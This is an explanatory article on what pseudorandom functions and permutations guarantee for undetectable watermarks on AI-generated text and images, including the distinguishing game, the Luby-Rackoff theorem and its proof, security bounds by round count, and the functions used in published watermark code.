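# What pseudorandom permutations can and cannot guarantee for hidden watermarks on AI-generated text and images

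## What does it mean for a watermark on AI output to be undetectable?

A watermark on AI output is a signal that a provider adds to text, images or other media during or after generation, and that a detector with the right key can recognise. The name comes from papermaking, where mills have used wire patterns in their moulds since the thirteenth century to mark each sheet with its maker's identity. Watermarks on AI output can help platforms trace machine-made disinformation, teachers check essays, and developers keep a model's own output out of its next training set. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act also requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way. The main alternative to watermarking is a classifier that looks for unintended differences between human and machine writing. These classifiers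 become less accurate as models improve, and OpenAI withdrew its own because of low accuracy.

A watermark might lower the quality of a model's output, because a signal strong enough for a detector to find may also change what the model writes. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) addresses this concern with a definition from cryptography. A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can use any efficient test to tell marked output from unmarked output, even after sending the model many prompts they choose.

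### Where a signal can hide

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model deterministically computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 100,277 entries for GPT-4. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and calls the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the response.

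Suppose only two words are possible next, "river" with probability p and "lake" with probability 1 − p. The sampler draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and writes "river" if u is at most p, otherwise "lake". Normally u comes from the computer's source of random numbers and nobody keeps it, but a provider can compute u from a secret key instead. As long as u still looks uniform, "river" still appears with probability p. Somebody with the key can recompute u and see that "river" tends to appear where u is small. This detector needs neither p nor the prompt, which a teacher checking a suspicious essay would not have. Christ and colleagues extend the method to larger vocabularies by writing each token as a string of about 17 bits and choosing the bits one by one.

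If p is 1, the value of u makes no difference, so the scheme cannot embed a signal. This happens when a prompt asks for a fixed sentence word for word. The amount of randomness that went into a text (its empirical entropy, defined in a later section) therefore limits every scheme of this kind.

A diffusion image generator starts by drawing a long vector of independent random numbers, called the latent, from a bell curve. A neural network then removes noise from the latent over a series of steps, guided by the prompt, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Each number in the starting latent is equally likely to be positive or negative. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) replace these random signs with a keyed pattern and leave the sizes of the numbers random. Their detector runs the diffusion approximately backwards to estimate the starting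 signs.

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, use one template for both cases, which in principle suits any medium. They replace the random numbers that a generator uses with keyed numbers that look random. This replacement has to happen during generation. Gunn and colleagues point out that a mark added to a finished picture cannot be undetectable in this sense without further assumptions, because anyone who has the unmarked picture can compare the two.

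### The distinguishing game

The exact definition takes the form of a game. The provider draws a secret key at random. An observer, which may be any efficient algorithm, then gets access to two boxes. The reference box always contains the original model. The test box contains either the original model again or its watermarked version. The observer may send any prompts to either box, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers, and finally outputs 1 for "marked" or 0 for "unmarked". Its advantage is

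advantage = | Pr[output 1 when the test box is marked] − Pr[output 1 when the test box is unmarked] |

where the probabilities run over the choice of key, the sampler's randomness and any coin flips the observer makes. An observer that always answers "marked" has advantage 0. One that answers "marked" for 60% of marked boxes and 50% of unmarked ones has advantage 0.1.

Some papers score the game differently. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025), the observer can query the marked model freely and then receives a single text, which is marked or unmarked with equal probability. Advantage is defined as | Pr[correct guess] − 1/2 |, so the 60/50 observer, who is right 55% of the time, scores only 0.05. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2017) shows that a game's two scores always differ by a factor of two, so the difference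 matters only when comparing numbers across papers.

A watermark is undetectable if every efficient observer has negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined relative to a security parameter λ, which can be thought of as the length of the key in bits. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is bounded by some polynomial in λ. A function of λ is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/λᶜ for every constant c, so 1/2^λ is negligible but 1/λ⁵ is not. This definition is chosen so that a negligible chance of success stays negligible even if an attacker repeats the attack polynomially many times, since repetition multiplies the chance by at most a polynomial.

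Boneh and Shoup warn that these definitions capture the everyday ideas "only very crudely", because they describe what happens as keys grow, without giving a figure for any particular key. For practical purposes, they suggest considering an attacker with 10,000 computers and ten years, and an advantage around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Rosulek estimates in *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* that, at 2018 cloud rates, 2⁷⁵ processor cycles would cost about $130 million and 2¹²⁸ cycles would cost more than humanity has ever produced.

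In the game, the observer has an unmarked copy of the model to compare with, which users of a commercial model rarely have. This comparison makes undetectability a guarantee of quality. If the watermark made answers worse by any measure that a computer can evaluate efficiently, over one response or thousands, the observer could compute that measure on both boxes and win. The observer gets neither the key nor the detector. A provider who publishes the key gives up undetectability, although the text stays just as good by any measure that does not depend on the key.

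### Three senses of "undetectable"

The game does not test whether readers notice the mark or whether the mark leaves the statistics of the output exactly unchanged, though "undetectable" might mean either in ordinary speech. A toy model makes the differences among these three meanings exact. Its only words are "river" and "lake", each has probability 1/2 at every step regardless of the earlier words, and a response is 256 words long. An unmarked response is then equivalent to 256 fair coin flips.

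A watermark that readers would not notice can still be detected by counting words. Suppose the provider raises the probability of "river" to 55%. An average response now contains about 141 rivers instead of 128, but about 6% of unmarked responses contain at least that many. An observer who counts across 100 responses, however, should find about 14,080 rivers from the marked model and 12,800 from the unmarked one, each with a standard deviation of roughly 80. A cut-off halfway between these totals gives the observer an advantage of practically 1. Real schemes of this type use a key to split the dictionary into a green list, which the generator favours, and a red list, which it avoids. In slides on their work, Christ and colleagues give the example of a model that mentions bananas less than it should because "banana" is on the red list.

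Marked and unmarked outputs are **statistically identical** when their distributions agree exactly, so no amount of computing power can help tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap by statistical distance, which is half the sum, over all possible responses, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Identical distributions have distance 0, while a mark that makes one of two equally likely words appear 55% of the time gives a distance of 0.05. Suppose the key is 256 secret coin flips, made once, and the marked toy model answers every prompt with the text they spell out. Averaged over keys, all 2²⁵⁶ texts are equally likely, just as they are without a mark, so an observer who sees one response has advantage 0. Two prompts are enough to detect this mark, because the marked model always gives the same response twice, which the unmarked model does with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.

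Serious proposals have the same weakness in a milder form. Christ and Gunn observe that if a provider reuses one random seed for all responses, the first word of every response is biased the same way. Such schemes are usually called distortion-free, but the term means little unless one specifies whether it covers one token, one response or many. Gaussian Shading, an image watermark, draws every starting latent from one secret region of the latent space. Its designers proved that a single marked image has the same distribution as a single unmarked one, but Gunn and colleagues found that several images made from one prompt under one key are visibly similar.

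Cryptographers use "undetectable" to mean **computationally indistinguishable**, a definition that relies on pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a keyed function whose outputs look, without the key, like those of a truly random function. Bellare and Rogaway, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, describe a person typing inputs into a terminal and reading the outputs. The computer either runs the PRF under a random key or answers each new input with a fresh random string, giving the same answer whenever an input repeats. The function is a good PRF if the person cannot work out which the computer is doing. The algorithm can be public as long as the key is secret.

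With a PRF F, the toy model can carry a mark that stays undetectable over many prompts. It picks the first 128 words by fair coin flips, applies F to them under a 128-bit key, and writes the 128 output bits as the remaining words. The detector recomputes the second half from the first and checks that they match. To bound the advantage of an observer who sees q responses, we replace F with a truly random function. By the definition of a PRF, no efficient observer can detect this replacement with more than negligible advantage. With the random function, the second half of each response is a fresh random string unless two responses share a first half, which has probability at most q²/2¹²⁹. So the observer's advantage is at most that of the best efficient attack on F plus q²/2¹²⁹. For a billion responses, the second term is about 2⁻⁶⁹.

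An observer with unlimited computing power would still win this game with two responses, by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys and checking whether any is consistent with both. If the pair is marked, one key always is. The probability that any key is consistent with an unmarked pair is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The keyed-half scheme is therefore not statistically identical to the unmarked model. No watermark can be statistically identical across unlimited prompts, so Zhao and colleagues define undetectability only computationally.

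### Permutations, block ciphers and one-way functions

A pseudorandom permutation (PRP) is a keyed invertible function that looks like a random shuffle of its inputs to anyone without the key. It never gives two different inputs the same output, whereas a random function occasionally does. A PRP is strong if it still looks like a random shuffle even to an observer who can also choose outputs and see the inputs that produced them.

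A block cipher is a practical keyed permutation on blocks of fixed length. The older standard, DES, uses 64-bit blocks and a 56-bit key, while AES-128 uses 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key. Cryptographers assume that AES behaves as a pseudorandom permutation (PRP), and engineers usually use it when a proof requires one.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The standard example is multiplying two large primes, which a computer does almost instantly. Rosulek lists factoring the product among the problems with no known efficient algorithm on ordinary computers, though quantum computers have one in theory.

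Lynn's *Pseudo-Random Permutations* explains that a one-way function can be used to build a generator that stretches a short random seed, the generator to build a PRF, and the PRF to build a PRP. Luby and Rackoff's *How to Construct Pseudo-random Permutations from Pseudo-random Functions* proves the last step, and the next section explains the proof. The PRF matters most for watermarks, and Christ and colleagues need to assume only that one-way functions exist. Their guarantee is conditional, since it holds only if the underlying function is secure, and an efficient test that exposed their watermark would also break that function. This condition is useful because cryptographers have far more experience judging such functions than judging watermarks.

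### Four separate properties

Undetectability concerns what outsiders can learn from the provider's output. A usable watermark needs other properties too, and these do not follow from it.

Soundness means that the detector rarely flags content made without the key. The strict version requires the probability of a false alarm to be negligible for every text fixed before the provider draws the key. Covering every text matters because a detector that is accurate on average could still make most of its mistakes on one group of writers. Christ and colleagues note that heuristic detectors do this with non-native speakers of English.

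A watermark is robust if the detector still finds it after a stated kind and amount of change. The kind has to be stated because no sound scheme survives every change. An editor can remove any mark by discarding the text and writing a new one. At a minimum, the detector must find the watermark in unedited output that was generated with enough randomness. Without this requirement, a scheme that adds no mark and has a detector that never reports one would count as an undetectable, sound and unforgeable watermark.

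A watermark resists forging if no efficient attacker, even after studying marked outputs, can make content that the provider did not generate pass the provider's detector.

The examples below take the properties two at a time and show that one can hold without the other. Several use the toy schemes above, and one uses a digital signature, a tag that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given text and that anyone can check.

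| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Undetectable, not sound | The generator adds no mark and the detector fires on every text |
| Sound, not undetectable | Every response ends with the same secret 128-word string |
| Undetectable, not robust | The keyed-half scheme, where one changed word spoils the match |
| Robust, not undetectable | The fixed-text scheme, with a detector that tolerates 25 changed words |
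| Undetectable, forgeable | The keyed-half scheme plus 100 coin-flip words that the detector ignores: an attacker keeps the marked part and rewrites the rest |
| Resists forging, not undetectable | A digital signature in plain view under every response |
| Sound, not robust | The secret closing string, which an editor can delete |
| Robust, not sound | The detector that fires on every text |
| Sound, forgeable | The secret closing string, which an attacker can copy under any text |
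| Resists forging, not sound | None exists |
| Robust, forgeable | The fixed-text scheme with its tolerant detector: an attacker changes 25 words and the result passes |
| Resists forging, not robust | The visible signature, which fails after one changed word |

A watermark that resists forging must also be sound, because if some fixed text set off the detector by accident, a forger could submit it. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) distinguishes the two properties by what the attacker knows. Soundness covers only text that is independent of the key, so it assumes an attacker who has never seen a marked response or a detector's verdict, while a forger has seen many of both. The independence assumption may also be weakening for honest writers. Lin and colleagues argue that as marked text spreads, people absorb some of it, and their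 own prose may come to correlate with a provider's key.

Robustness conflicts with resistance to forging. If someone changes "the drug is safe" to "the drug is not safe" in a marked response, a robust detector still finds the mark, so the provider appears to have generated a sentence that it did not. If forging means passing off anything that differs from the provider's output by even a word, no single detector can be both robust and unforgeable. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes an unforgeable scheme that hides a digital signature inside an undetectable mark. Because the signature is fragile, the scheme is less robust than the mark would be alone.

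Zhao and colleagues prefer to run two algorithms on the same marked text, a tolerant one to detect whether a model was involved and a strict one to determine whether the provider can be held to the exact words. Lin and colleagues instead narrow the definition of a forgery to texts that are far from everything the attacker received from the model. Under that definition, they construct a watermark that is simultaneously undetectable, unforgeable and robust to a limited number of substitutions, but the small, malicious edit to the sentence about the drug no longer counts as a forgery.

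## What does the Luby-Rackoff theorem prove?

A block cipher has to be reversible so that the recipient of a message can decrypt it. A PRF may give two inputs the same output, so even someone with the key cannot always reverse it. *How to Construct Pseudorandom Permutations from Pseudorandom Functions* (Luby and Rackoff, 1988) showed how to build a PRP from any PRF. The construction came from DES, a block cipher that IBM had designed for the US government. Cipher designers at the time relied on rules of thumb, and Luby and Rackoff wanted to know whether any of the rules behind DES had a mathematical justification.

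### The Feistel round

The rule they chose bears the name of Horst Feistel. A Feistel round splits a block of 2m bits into a left half L and a right half R, each m bits long, and computes

(L, R) → (R, L ⊕ F(R)).

Here F is any function from m bits to m bits, and ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. XORing with the same string twice restores the original, so the round is reversible. Anyone who can compute F can recover L and R from the output (A, B), because R = A and L = B ⊕ F(A). This doesn't require inverting F, so F may send many inputs to the same output.

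For example, if m = 4, L = 1010, R = 0110 and F(0110) = 0011, the round outputs 0110 as its left half and 1010 ⊕ 0011 = 1001 as its right half. To undo the round, we compute F(0110) = 0011 again and XOR it with 1001, which gives back 1010.

A cipher repeats the round, usually with a different function each time. Four rounds with functions F₁ to F₄ produce four new half-blocks, each computed from the two before it:

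- X = L ⊕ F₁(R)
- Y = R ⊕ F₂(X)
- Z = X ⊕ F₃(Y)
- W = Y ⊕ F₄(Z)

The block is (R, X) after one round, (X, Y) after two, (Y, Z) after three and (Z, W) after four.

### Why one or two rounds are not enough

In the distinguishing game for permutations, the observer's box contains either the Feistel construction or a truly random permutation of all 2²ᵐ blocks.

An observer can distinguish one Feistel round from a random permutation with a single query, however good F₁ is. The round outputs (R, X), so the left half of the output always equals the right half of the query. A random permutation gives such an output with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the observer's advantage is 1 − 2⁻ᵐ.

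Two rounds output (X, Y), which no longer shows R directly. But X is only L masked by F₁(R), and the mask is the same whenever R is the same. Suppose the observer sends (L, R) and then (L′, R), with equal right halves. The left halves of the two answers satisfy

X ⊕ X′ = L ⊕ F₁(R) ⊕ L′ ⊕ F₁(R) = L ⊕ L′.

The observer knows L ⊕ L′ in advance, and a random permutation matches it with probability only about 2⁻ᵐ. *Notes for Lecture 15* (Trevisan, 2009) uses a simple case where L is all zeros and L′ is all ones, so the left halves of the two answers differ in every bit.

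This attack works only because the observer can choose inputs with the same right half. Naor and Reingold (1999) point out in *On the Construction of Pseudorandom Permutations* that two rounds already look random to someone who sees only the encryptions of random blocks. Random right halves rarely repeat, so F₁ gives nearly every X a fresh random mask. The X values then rarely repeat either, so F₂ does the same for Y. More rounds are needed to stop an observer from arranging a repeat.

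### The theorem, and the case for a fourth round

The Luby-Rackoff theorem shows that if the rounds use PRFs with independent keys, three rounds form a PRP and four form a strong PRP. A PRP has to withstand only forward queries, in which the observer chooses inputs, while a strong PRP also has to withstand inverse queries, in which the observer chooses outputs. Luby and Rackoff wrote out the three-round proof but omitted the four-round one, which they described as very similar. More than a decade later, Naor and Reingold knew of only one published proof of the four-round case, by Jacques Patarin.

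Three rounds fail as soon as the observer gets one inverse query. Luby and Rackoff's attack starts like the attack on two rounds, with forward queries on (L, R) and (L′, R). Call the answers (Y, Z) and (Y′, Z′). As before, X ⊕ X′ = L ⊕ L′, although the observer can no longer see X or X′. The observer then asks for the input that would produce the output

(Y′, Z′ ⊕ L ⊕ L′).

To answer, the box runs the rounds backwards. Undoing the third round gives Z′ ⊕ L ⊕ L′ ⊕ F₃(Y′). Since Z′ ⊕ F₃(Y′) = X′, this equals X′ ⊕ L ⊕ L′ = X. The observer has made the box reuse the middle value from the first query without seeing it. Undoing the second round gives a right half of Y′ ⊕ F₂(X), and F₂(X) = R ⊕ Y from the first query. So the right half of the answer is always R ⊕ Y ⊕ Y′, which the observer can compute beforehand. With a random permutation, this match occurs with probability about 2⁻ᵐ.

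The independence of the keys also matters. Suppose a designer reduces the number of keys by using one function F in every round. Each half-block is then the XOR of the half-block two places earlier with F of the one in between, and the same relation holds when the sequence is reversed. An observer who sends (L, R) and gets (Y, Z) from three rounds can therefore send (Z, Y) and always get (R, L). This works for any number of rounds. Naor and Reingold report more generally that three rounds stay insecure even if each round applies F a different number of times, and that four such rounds are never a strong PRP.

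### The proof

The four-round proof has a computational step, which assumes that F is a PRF, and a longer step that uses only probability. Trevisan presents the proof for an observer who makes q queries in either direction.

The computational step replaces the four PRFs with truly random functions, one at a time. This gives five versions of the cipher, the first using F in every round and the last using random functions in every round. Let ε be the largest advantage that any efficient observer has in telling F from a random function. Then no efficient observer can tell the first version from the last with an advantage above 4ε. If one could, it would tell some pair of neighbouring versions apart with an advantage above ε. Those neighbours differ in only one round, so an attacker given an unknown function, either F or random, could use it in that round, simulate the other three and run the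 observer on the resulting cipher. The attacker would then tell F from a random function with an advantage above ε, which contradicts the definition of ε.

The simulation has to be efficient, but a full table of a random function on 64-bit strings would take up 2⁷⁰ bits. So Luby and Rackoff have the attacker choose each random value only when the observer's queries require it, and store it in case the same input comes up again.

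From here on, the argument limits only the number of queries, so it holds even for an observer with unlimited computing power. The proof compares both the Feistel construction and the random permutation with a simpler box that answers every new query with 2m fresh coin flips. It assumes that the observer never makes a query whose answer follows from earlier ones, since such a query would reveal nothing new. The coin-flip box differs from a random permutation only if it repeats a block, which has probability at most q²/2²ᵐ⁺¹ among q answers.

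The last step is to compare how likely four Feistel rounds and the coin-flip box are to produce the answers in any possible record of the game. A record is a list of q distinct inputs and their q distinct outputs. The coin-flip box produces each answer with probability 2⁻²ᵐ, so it produces all q answers with probability 2^(−2mq).

Each query in the record has a known input (L, R) and output (Z, W). The first function, F₁, determines X = L ⊕ F₁(R), and the last, F₄, determines Y = W ⊕ F₄(Z). Trevisan (2009), in *Notes for Lecture 16*, calls F₁ and F₄ good for the record if no two queries have the same X and no two have the same Y. The bad event is that a value of X or Y repeats.

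The bad event is unlikely. Two queries, (L, R) and (L′, R′), share a value of X only if

F₁(R) ⊕ F₁(R′) = L ⊕ L′.

If R and R′ are equal, the left side is zero, so L and L′ would have to be equal, and the two queries would be the same. If R and R′ differ, then F₁(R) and F₁(R′) are independent random strings, and their XOR equals the required value with probability 2⁻ᵐ. There are fewer than q²/2 pairs of queries, so X repeats with probability at most q²/2ᵐ⁺¹. The same argument, applied from the output side with F₄, gives the same bound for Y, and the two bounds add up to q²/2ᵐ.

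If the bad event does not happen, the two middle rounds make the record look exactly random. Four rounds produce the record when, for every query,

F₂(X) = R ⊕ Y and F₃(Y) = X ⊕ Z.

Since all the X values differ, the first equation requires a random function to take q particular values at q different inputs. The second requires the same of F₃. These are 2q independent requirements, each met with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the record has probability 2^(−2mq), the same as with the coin-flip box.

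Every such record is therefore at least 1 − q²/2ᵐ times as likely with four Feistel rounds as with coin flips. The observer may have chosen later questions in the light of earlier answers, but this does not help, because the calculation holds for every record separately. Adding up the steps gives Trevisan's bound:

advantage ≤ 4ε + q²/2ᵐ + q²/2²ᵐ.

The same reasoning shows why three rounds are enough against forward queries. The first round keeps the X values distinct, and F₂ then turns them into random Y values, which rarely repeat, so Y doesn't need a fourth function to protect it. An observer with inverse queries, however, can choose Y directly, because it is the left half of a three-round output. In the attack on three rounds, the observer does this by submitting Y′ a second time.

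### How many queries does the bound allow?

For a 128-bit block, m is 64. If an observer makes 2²⁰ queries, or about a million, the main term of the bound is 2⁴⁰/2⁶⁴ = 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million. The last term is 2⁻⁸⁸, which makes no practical difference. At 2³² queries, or about 4.3 billion, the main term reaches 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing because no advantage can exceed 1. That many 16-byte blocks fill only 64 gibibytes. The table gives the main term, q²/2ᵐ, for three block sizes.

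| Queries | 64-bit block (m = 32) | 128-bit block (m = 64) | 256-bit block (m = 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻⁴⁴ | 2⁻¹⁰⁸ |
| 2¹⁶ | no guarantee | 2⁻³² | 2⁻⁹⁶ |
| 2²⁰ | no guarantee | 2⁻²⁴ | 2⁻⁸⁸ |
| 2³² | no guarantee | no guarantee | 2⁻⁶⁴ |

With DES-sized blocks, the theorem guarantees nothing once an attacker makes 65,536 queries, a limit that *Pseudo-Random Permutations* calls useless. Even with 128-bit blocks, it can't guarantee the advantage of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ that Boneh and Shoup suggest as a practical target, because the bound is already 2⁻⁶² after two queries.

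A weak bound can mean that the proof is wasteful or that the construction is weak. Here the construction is to blame. Patarin, in *Luby-Rackoff*, describes an attack that breaks four rounds with roughly 2^(m/2) forward queries. The observer keeps R fixed, varies L, and counts the pairs of queries that give the same value of L ⊕ Z. In the Feistel construction,

L ⊕ Z = F₁(R) ⊕ F₃(Y),

and F₁(R) never changes. So two queries match whenever their values of F₃(Y) agree. This can happen because F₃ sends two different Y values to the same output, or because the Y values were equal to begin with. Each has probability of about 2⁻ᵐ, so matches are about twice as frequent as they are with a random permutation. For m = 64 and 2³⁶ queries, the observer should find about 128 matches with a random permutation and 256 with four Feistel rounds. The standard deviation of the first count is about 11, so the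 observer will almost never confuse the two.

### More rounds and simpler rounds

Extra rounds raise the limit, up to a ceiling near 2ᵐ queries. Maurer and Pietrzak, in *The Security of Many-Round Luby-Rackoff Pseudo-Random Permutations*, explain the ceiling by counting random bits. The tables of r random functions contain r × m × 2ᵐ random bits. Each answer from a random permutation carries more than m bits of randomness until the observer has seen nearly all the blocks. After r × 2ᵐ queries, a random permutation's answers therefore contain more randomness than the Feistel construction's tables, and an observer with unlimited computing power can tell the construction from a random permutation.

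Maurer and Pietrzak proved in 2003 that the limit approaches this ceiling as the number of rounds grows. For 6r − 1 rounds and q queries in both directions, they bound the advantage by

q²/2²ᵐ⁻² + q^(r+1)/2^(r(m−3)−1).

With r = 4 (23 rounds) and m = 64, the bound at 2³² queries is about 2⁻⁶², whereas the four-round theorem guarantees nothing at that many queries. The 23-round bound stops giving any guarantee just below 2⁴⁹ queries.

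Patarin showed later that year that seven rounds are enough against forward queries, and ten against queries in both directions, if the number of queries is well below 2^(m(1−δ)). These round counts stay the same for any positive δ, however small. The table shows how many queries an observer needs to attack fewer rounds, according to results Patarin collected. Entries with "at least" are proven lower limits, so the real number may be higher.

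| Rounds | Forward queries only | Forward and inverse queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | about 2^(m/2) | 3 |
| 4 | about 2^(m/2) | about 2^(m/2) |
| 5 | at least 2^(5m/6) | at least 2^(m/2) |
| 6 | at least 2^(5m/6) | at least 2^(5m/6) |

Patarin also conjectured a statement about systems of XOR equations that would bring the security bound for six rounds close to the ceiling, and published a proof two years later. In *Proof of Mirror Theory for a Wide Range of ξ_max*, Cogliati, Dutta and colleagues (2022), including Patarin, report that this proof had gaps that were hard to fix. They gave the first complete proof for a wide range of cases and used it to update the bound for six rounds.

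Naor and Reingold improved the theorem in a different way. In the proof above, F₁ and F₄ only have to keep the X and Y values from repeating, while F₂ and F₃ supply all the randomness in the answers. Preventing repeats does not require cryptography, so Naor and Reingold replace the first and last rounds with simple permutations of the whole block. One example is h(x) = a·x + b, where a and b are secret random values, a is not zero, and the arithmetic takes place in a finite field with 2²ᵐ elements. For any two different inputs, the pair of outputs is equally likely to be any pair of different blocks. The chance that the two outputs agree in a given half is then below 2⁻ᵐ, which is small enough for the bound on the bad event.

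Naor and Reingold's version calls a PRF twice per block instead of four times, and its bound is 2ε + q²/2ᵐ + q²/2²ᵐ. The two middle rounds can share one function, because the outer layer h hides the symmetry that an observer would otherwise exploit. The original four-round construction is a special case, since a Feistel round with a random function also keeps repeats rare enough. The proof is also simpler, because the designer of a new variant has to check only that its outer layers do the same.

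### When the observer has more access

In the standard game, the observer can query the whole permutation but not the functions inside it. Maurer and Pietrzak cite a result by Ramzan and Reyzin that four rounds stay secure even if the observer can also query the two middle functions. In a stricter game, all the round functions are public, and the construction must still be able to replace an ideal random permutation. According to *Indifferentiability of 6-round Luby-Rackoff* (Nandi, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2025), Coron, Patarin and Seurin showed in 2008 that five rounds are insecure in this setting and published a proof that six are enough. Holenstein, Künzler and Tessaro found a problem with the six-round proof in 2011 and proved security for 14 rounds instead.

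The answer also changes if an observer can make quantum queries, which send the box a superposition of many blocks at once. The box must be able to process quantum inputs, so owning a quantum computer is not enough to make these queries, and the probability step of the original proof already allows unlimited computing power. Known attacks break three rounds using forward quantum queries and four rounds using quantum queries in both directions. Hosoyamada and Iwata announced a proof in 2019 that four rounds resist forward quantum queries, but Bhaumik and colleagues later found a gap in it, according to *Indistinguishability Lifting for Keyed Oracles, Compressed Ideal Cipher, and More Applications* (2026).

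*Compressed Permutation Oracles* (Carolan, 2025) proves that seven rounds form a strong PRP even against quantum queries. The guarantee holds until the number of queries reaches the order of 2^(m/6). For m = 64 this is only about 1,600 queries, ignoring constant factors, but Carolan thinks the true limit is higher.

### What the theorem leaves open about DES and AES

The Luby-Rackoff theorem shows how to build a secure pseudorandom permutation from a secure pseudorandom function (PRF). It does not show that any particular function is a PRF, so it does not prove that any cipher in use is secure.

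DES comes closest to the theorem, with 16 Feistel rounds on 32-bit halves, but it violates both of the theorem's conditions. Its round functions are, in Luby and Rackoff's words, "not at all pseudorandom". Each one passes its input through eight small lookup tables, and each input bit reaches at most two of them. Flipping one bit therefore leaves at least 24 of the 32 output bits unchanged, in predictable positions. A random function would do this with probability at most 2⁻²⁴. The round keys are not independent either, because DES derives all sixteen 48-bit keys, 768 bits in total, from a single 56-bit key. Luby and Rackoff concluded that their theorem partly justifies the use of Feistel rounds but is only weak evidence for DES as a whole.

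AES is not a Feistel cipher. Each of its rounds replaces every byte of the block according to a fixed table, mixes the bytes together (except in the last round) and XORs in a round key. Each of these steps is reversible, so AES does not need the Feistel structure to be invertible, and the Luby-Rackoff theorem does not apply to it. The security proof for a watermark built on AES therefore assumes that AES is a PRP and does not use the theorem. (The next section explains how to build a PRF from such a permutation.) *Quantum Security of XOR of Permutations via Fourier Analysis* (2026) describes this assumption as the standard model in the field and attributes that to the wide adoption of DES and AES.

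The evidence for the assumption is that cryptographers have tried to break AES since before its adoption in 2001 and have failed. They measure progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds. AES-128 has ten rounds, and in July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced an improved attack on seven of them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview made the best earlier attack of this type 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks, far more data than anyone could store, and it does not extend to the full cipher. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) sees no threat to AES and suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result.

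Failed attacks are stronger evidence of security when people have tried harder to break the scheme. The same model also attacked HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review, and within about 60 hours of work it found a weakness that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. AES has been studied much more closely for 25 years, so its record is far stronger evidence, though of a different kind from a proof.

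## What can a block cipher do inside a watermark?

A watermark needs numbers that look random to outsiders but that the detector can recompute. A pseudorandom function (PRF) provides them. A block cipher such as AES can replace the PRF, with the small drawback that, after enough calls, an observer could notice that its outputs for different inputs never repeat.

### What the published proofs assume

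Proofs of undetectability for text mostly assume a PRF or a pseudorandom code (PRC), an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024) follows Christ and colleagues in drawing its random numbers from a PRF. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives undetectability from the pseudorandomness of a PRC. The image scheme in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) needs both a PRF and a PRC. A proof that assumes a PRF holds for any secure PRF, so the programmer can choose which one to use.

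*ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses AES-CMAC, which applies AES to turn an input of any length into a 128-bit output. It converts the first 64 bits to a number between 0 and 1. The code also accepts BLAKE3 and KMAC256, two keyed hash functions. But ByteMark raises the probability of high-scoring tokens, so no PRF could make it undetectable.

Other code uses weaker functions. The program printed with *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) hashes the key and the tokens with SHA-256, but uses the result to seed NumPy's ordinary random generator, which is not cryptographically secure. A comment in the code marks where another function can go. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a function that adds the token numbers and the key with fixed weights, then scrambles the sum with XORShift, a fast public mixing step. Because the key is only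 one term in the sum, two inputs whose token terms have the same total give the same output under every key. A random function would do this only by chance. The function is therefore not a cryptographic PRF, and a proof that assumes one does not apply to this code.

As of December 2026, no published watermark appears to use a Luby-Rackoff permutation. Searches of the preprint literature for watermarks that use Feistel rounds, format-preserving encryption or strong PRPs found none. The nearest match is *Waterfall* (Lau, Niu et al., 2024), which defines keyed "pseudorandom permutations" of the vocabulary and their inverses. At each step, its generator shuffles the model's scores for the possible next tokens, adds a wave-shaped signal and reverses the shuffle. But *Waterfall* derives the keys for these shuffles from a hash function and uses no Feistel cipher, and the added signal changes the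 model's probabilities.

A watermark designer has little reason to use the Luby-Rackoff construction. A designer who has a PRF already has what the watermark needs, and building a permutation from it would only add PRF calls and weaken the guarantee. A designer who starts from AES needs to do the reverse and turn a permutation into a function. *Luby-Rackoff Backwards*, by Bellare, Krovetz and Rogaway, is named after this reverse problem.

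### The switching lemma

The switching lemma measures what is lost when a permutation stands in for a function. An observer who makes q different queries can tell a random permutation of n-bit blocks from a random function with advantage at most

q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

The proof compares the two boxes record by record, as the four-round proof did. Let N = 2ⁿ, and take any record in which the q answers are all different. A random function gives these answers with probability 1/N^q. A random permutation gives them with probability 1/(N(N − 1)…(N − q + 1)), because each answer rules out one value for the next. The first probability divided by the second is

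(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N)…(1 − (q − 1)/N).

Such a product is at least 1 minus the sum of the fractions, which is 1 − q(q − 1)/2N. So each record that the permutation can produce is nearly as likely with the function. The function's remaining probability, at most q(q − 1)/2N, is the chance that it produces a record with a repeat, and the observer's advantage cannot exceed that chance. As in the four-round proof, this bound also holds for adaptive queries.

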